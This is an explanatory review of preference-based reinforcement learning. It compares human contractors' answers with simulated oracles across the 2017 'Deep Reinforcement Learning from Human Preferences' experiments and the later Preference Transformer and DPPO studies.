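The clips in a pair could start from different states, which most earlier methods had not allowed. For the Atari games, the experimenters instructed contractors to ignore how the player had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. They also removed hints from the environment. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, and they stopped ending a robot's run when it fell over, because the ending gives information about the task. They replaced the ending with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the learner had to infer from the answers.

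### Seven hundred answers for a robot, 5,500 for a game

The eight robot tasks included a hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and an arm that reaches for a dot. Christiano and colleagues added the cart-pole because it was typical of earlier work. The seven Atari games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The researchers also trained three behaviours that had no reward function, and judged these themselves.

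| Task | Answers from people | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot task | 700 | about 35 to 58 minutes |
| Each Atari game | 5,500 | about 5 hours |
| Hopper doing repeated backflips | 900 | under an hour |
| Two-legged "cheetah" running on one leg | 800 | under an hour |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | not stated |

The contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds per answer, which accounts for the time spent on the robot tasks. At that pace, the 5,500 answers for the games would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. The paper gives a maximum of 5 hours, so the contractors on the games must have averaged close to 3 seconds per answer.

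These were about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had used, but Christiano and colleagues estimate that they took less than ten times as much human time. Their clips lasted one to two seconds. The 15 bicycle queries of 2014 could have required up to 80 minutes of viewing, longer than people took to answer 700 queries about clips. Clips can also be too short, because people need some time just to understand the situation. The experimenters therefore looked for the shortest length at which judging time rose in proportion to clip length.

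The judges saw 0.55% of the training in an Atari game, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 of the 50 million steps. This fits the "less than 1%" in the revised abstract better than the "about 0.1%" that Christiano and colleagues gave in the conference version. At 15 steps per second, 50 million steps are about 930 hours of play. The computing for one game cost about $25, and 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so a method that needed fewer answers would have saved little money.

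### People and the oracle, task by task

Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with a simulated oracle, which picked the clip with the higher true reward and declared a tie when the rewards were equal. They also trained policies directly on the true reward and evaluated every policy by that reward.

| Task | Oracle's answers, compared with the true reward | People's answers, compared with the oracle's |
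|---|---|---|
| Ant | nearly as good with 700 answers | clearly better |
| The other seven robot tasks | nearly as good with 700 answers | from half as efficient to equally efficient |
| Enduro | difficult to learn with either | better, and also better than A3C with the true reward |
| Q*bert | slower, but close in the end | worse, with no policy that beat the first level |
| BeamRider, Pong | equal or close with 3,300 answers | similar or slightly worse on most games |
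| Seaquest | slower, but close in the end | similar or slightly worse on most games |
| Breakout, Space Invaders | never equal, but much better than at the start | similar or slightly worse on most games |

"Half as efficient" means that 700 answers from people were about as useful as 350 from the oracle. On the games, 5,500 answers from people often did about as well as 3,300 from the oracle.

People did better than simulated oracles where they recognised progress that the true reward missed. In Enduro, the player scores by overtaking cars, and random driving rarely overtakes any. An oracle scores two clips without a pass equally, but the contractors tended to prefer the one in which the car was catching up. The mountain car's usual reward has the same problem, because it doesn't distinguish between two failed runs. In the ant task, the contractors had instructions to prioritise standing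 upright, and this guidance helped more than the true reward's bonus for staying upright.

A learned reward can work better than the true one even when an oracle answers the queries. With 1,400 oracle answers, the robots did slightly better on average with the learned reward than with the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the network assigns value to everything that usually comes before a reward, so the robot is rewarded sooner.

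"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" offers three possible reasons why people did worse than the simulated oracle on most games: mistakes, disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run, and an uneven working pace, which concentrated the answers on a few stages of training. The uneven pace has nothing to do with judgment. It also spoiled the hopper's learning curve, after one contractor departed from the usual schedule. An experiment with an oracle can't reveal this problem, because the oracle answers every query immediately. For Q*bert, the paper suggests that people did worse because short clips of the game are confusing.

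The small differences are unreliable because each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results are averages of five runs for robots and three for games. For two of the robots, the cheetah and the reaching arm, one of the experimenters gave the answers.

The contractors also had little room to express their own preferences. They were told to judge the hopper first by its movement to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The experimenters had also removed from the rewards the penalty for using a lot of force, because people can't see force in a video. These choices made the contractors' task more like the oracle's, but some differences remained. The cart-pole often rolled off the side of the screen, where the oracle still had the pole's angle but a contractor had to answer "can't tell".

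### Weak preference models or weak policy training

The 2017 results suggest two possible reasons the earlier experiments were small. Linear utilities over designed features may have been unable to express what the judge wanted in a larger task, or reinforcement learning may not yet have been able to train a large policy, whatever the reward.

The dates support the second explanation for the first half of the period. Mnih and colleagues first reported learning Atari games from pixels in 2013, and published the better-known version in 2015. TRPO appeared in 2015 and A3C in 2016. None of these methods existed when the 2011 and 2012 papers came out, so even a perfect preference model would not have let Akrour or Wilson train an agent to play Atari. Christiano and colleagues published only a year after A3C. Wirth and colleagues drew the same connection in their survey, observing that the tasks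 had been of limited complexity and suggesting deep reinforcement learning as a way to get policies that work directly from sensor readings.

The true rewards in the robot tasks are all quadratic functions of the robot's observations, and Christiano and colleagues remark that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks. A linear utility could have represented the rewards if its features were the observations, their squares and their pairwise products. With 20 observations, that makes 230 features, fewer than the 700 used for the swing-up in 2016. So researchers in 2012 already had a suitable preference model for the robot tasks but lacked an algorithm to train the policy.

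The games' rewards, by contrast, depend on events such as a ball passing a paddle, which a short list of products of pixel values won't identify. The learner therefore needed a deep network for the games' rewards as well as for the policy.

But a large reward model needs more answers, so the time each answer takes matters. Wirth and colleagues credit the 2017 method with a great improvement in scale and more expressive utility functions, but note that it requires a large number of preferences. They thought progress could come from either making kernel methods work on larger problems or making neural networks work with less data. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues had needed two queries for the cart-pole, using nine features and whole runs. The 2017 work used 700 queries on the same kind of task, although this was a fixed budget and not the smallest number that would have worked. If each query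 had required watching two five-minute rides, 700 of them would have taken almost 120 hours. Short clips were therefore a third requirement for the larger scale, and Wilson and colleagues had already had that idea in 2012.

An experiment could separate the explanations by combining old and new parts, such as a linear utility over quadratic features with TRPO, or a neural reward with an evolutionary search. Christiano and colleagues tested six modifications of their method, including random queries and a single reward network, but they did not test either of these combinations. The evidence for the robots is therefore indirect, though it favours weak policy training as the main obstacle.

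### Why oracles remained standard

Even in 2017, a simulated oracle gave most of the answers. Christiano and colleagues used simulated answers to test six modifications of their method and find out which parts mattered. Five of the modified versions learned from comparisons, and each was run five times on each robot task, with 700 answers per run. That makes 17,500 answers per task, which would have taken a contractor about 19 hours.

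Another reason was that results are hard to grade without a known reward. Christiano and colleagues had none for the backflips, so they could only judge the behaviour themselves and publish videos of it. They write that tests with known rewards help to show whether a method is effective, but that the ultimate purpose is to solve tasks without known rewards.

Later researchers also wanted results they could compare with earlier ones. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref entirely from simulated judges, and Cheng and colleagues tested RIME mostly on such judges. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) included an oracle because earlier papers had done so, but they called it less realistic than a human judge and reported its results for reference. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) gave the same reason in *Preference Transformer* and warned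 that such tests can be misleading. Both teams called the oracle a scripted teacher and also tested the same methods with people.

### The same methods with people and with a script

Kim and colleagues doubted two assumptions in the usual formula: that the reward of a time step depends only on the current state and action, and that the judge gives every step equal weight. Their model replaces the plain sum with

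Σ wₜ·r̂ₜ

The reward r̂ₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step t, and the weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, computes both. If all the weights are 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the formula is the same as the one from 2017.

They compared this model with a per-step reward network like the one from 2017, and with a network that had a memory of earlier steps but gave every step equal weight. Each model learned from between 100 and 1,000 answers per task, about pairs of 100-step segments picked at random from recorded behaviour. An *offline* reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from recorded runs without collecting new ones, then trained the policy on the learned reward.

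This design allows a cleaner comparison of judges than the one in 2017 because the judges' answers had no influence on the questions. When learning is interactive, a judge's early answers affect the policy, which affects later questions, as Akrour and colleagues found in their grid world.

Each cell in the table gives the score with the oracle's answers, then the score with people's answers. In the first two groups, scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. Robot arm scores are success rates in per cent. All scores are averages over four data sets and eight training runs.

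| Tasks | True reward | Per-step reward | Reward with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 59 | 26 / 20 | 39 / 24 | 50 / 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 80 / 62 | 86 / 71 | 80 / 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 77 / 73 | 73 / 69 | 78 / 75 |

On the hopping and walking tasks, the ranking of the methods depended on the judge. The network with memory came first when the oracle judged, and the Preference Transformer tied with the remaining method, but the Preference Transformer was well ahead with human judges.

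The averages hide a good deal of variation. About three quarters of the per-step network's drop on hopping and walking comes from one data set, recorded while a hopper was still learning, where its score was 63 with the oracle and 12 with people. On the two walking data sets, the type of judge made little difference to any of the methods. And the Preference Transformer's nearly equal scores in the maze conceal two large differences in opposite directions:

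| Large maze | Oracle's answers | People's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs recorded with hand-picked goals | 23 | 42 |
| Runs recorded with random starts and goals | 45 | 20 |

So even on one maze layout, we can't say whether people's answers are better or worse than an oracle's. The standard deviations cover eight training runs on the same set of answers, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with another person, or with the same person on another day.

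An error in the maze benchmark further weakens the first row of results. An and colleagues found that the recorded robots were heading for many different goals, but the test always used the same one. When they corrected the test, the scores of the offline algorithm that Kim's group had used fell from 55–66 with the true reward to 1.5–14.5.

### What the people saw that the script missed

Kim and colleagues had people and the oracle judge the same pairs and found frequent disagreement on every task. In one pair from the maze, the oracle preferred the robot that was closer to the goal, although it had flipped onto its back. The person preferred the one that was still on its feet. In another pair, the oracle's choice did not reflect that a walker was falling over. Each time, the person considered what was about to happen, while the oracle only added up the rewards for what had already happened.

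Some of this disagreement came from the instructions. People were told to mark down a hopper that landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further. Kim and colleagues graded the policies by the true reward, which combines forward speed, a bonus for staying up and a penalty for effort. A policy that followed people's answers perfectly could therefore lose points for moving more cautiously, so a lower score with those answers doesn't always mean they were worse.

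To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues also compared the trained maze robots directly, without knowing which method had produced each run. They preferred the Preference Transformer's robots to those of both other methods. These judgments came from the same group that had designed the method and supplied the training answers.

People may not add up rewards when they judge a segment. Kim and colleagues cite a 2022 study of simple grid worlds that also found disagreement between people and oracles. In that study, Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Like the correction for starting states that Wirth and colleagues suggested in their survey, this can reverse a preference when one run had an easier start. A learner based on summed rewards will draw the wrong conclusion from a person who judges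 by regret, even if that person never makes a mistake.

The Preference Transformer's scores with human judges are indirect evidence that the usual formula is wrong. The transformer differs from the per-step network in architecture as well as formula, and it also did much better in the maze when the oracle's answers followed the usual formula exactly. A more direct test would compare how well each formula predicts human answers held out from training.

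In one case, people did express a preference that the usual oracle, which adds up per-step rewards, could not. Kim and colleagues used 300 answers from people to train a hopper to turn two backflips in a single jump. A reward that depends only on the current state can't count rotations, because the hopper looks the same after the first flip as after the second. The per-step network failed to learn the behaviour.

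### A baseline that did worse with the oracle

An and colleagues dropped the reward function altogether. Their method, DPPO, first trains a network to predict the judge's answers and uses it to label more pairs of recorded segments. It then adjusts the policy so that its actions are closer to those in the preferred segment than to those in the other. If d₁ is the average distance from the policy's actions to those in the preferred segment, and d₂ the distance to the rejected one, the policy's score for a pair is

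ln[exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−λ·d₂))]

With λ = 1, only the difference between the distances would matter, and the policy could move away from both segments without penalty. With λ = 0.5, moving from distances of 1 and 2 to distances of 2 and 3 lowers the score from −0.69 to −0.97. Wilson and colleagues also compared policies with preferred runs by distance, but their method needed new runs from matching starting states. DPPO works with recorded runs.

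For comparison, An and colleagues combined the Preference Transformer's reward model with two offline algorithms, IQL and CQL. With people's answers on six running, hopping and walking data sets, DPPO averaged 79, the IQL combination 68 and the CQL combination 62. When an oracle gave the answers instead, DPPO and the IQL combination did about as well as before, but the CQL combination did markedly worse. They report this result in a chart and conclude that researchers shouldn't treat people's answers and an oracle's as interchangeable.

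This drop is surprising, because the oracle's answers came from the same reward that determined the score. It also differs from most of the results in *Preference Transformer*, where the simpler methods usually did worse with people. The two combinations used the same type of reward model, so the difference must be related to how each offline algorithm used the learned rewards. An and colleagues don't explain it further. People's attention to balance may have produced a reward that was easier to learn from, as it did for the ant in 2017, but nobody has shown this for CQL.

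The two 2023 studies are not independent, because An and colleagues reused the human answers that Kim and colleagues had published for the hopper and the walker. We can therefore see how much the scores vary when the human answers stay the same. On recordings of the hopper while it was still learning, Kim and colleagues report a score of 85 for the Preference Transformer with IQL. An and colleagues used the same 500 answers and the published code for both the Preference Transformer and IQL, and got 60. This 25-point difference is larger than most of the differences between people and oracles in either paper.

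The people in these two studies were not typical users. Kim and colleagues gave the answers themselves, because they thought control tasks need judges who know robotics and crowdworkers' answers can be noisy. An and colleagues also gave their own answers for tasks that had no published ones. The 2017 contractors and the five students who taught the backflip with RIME were closer to the intended users of these methods. The labelling times are also doubtful, since Kim and colleagues report at most ten minutes for some sets of 500 answers, an average of at most 1.2 seconds for each pair of three-second clips.
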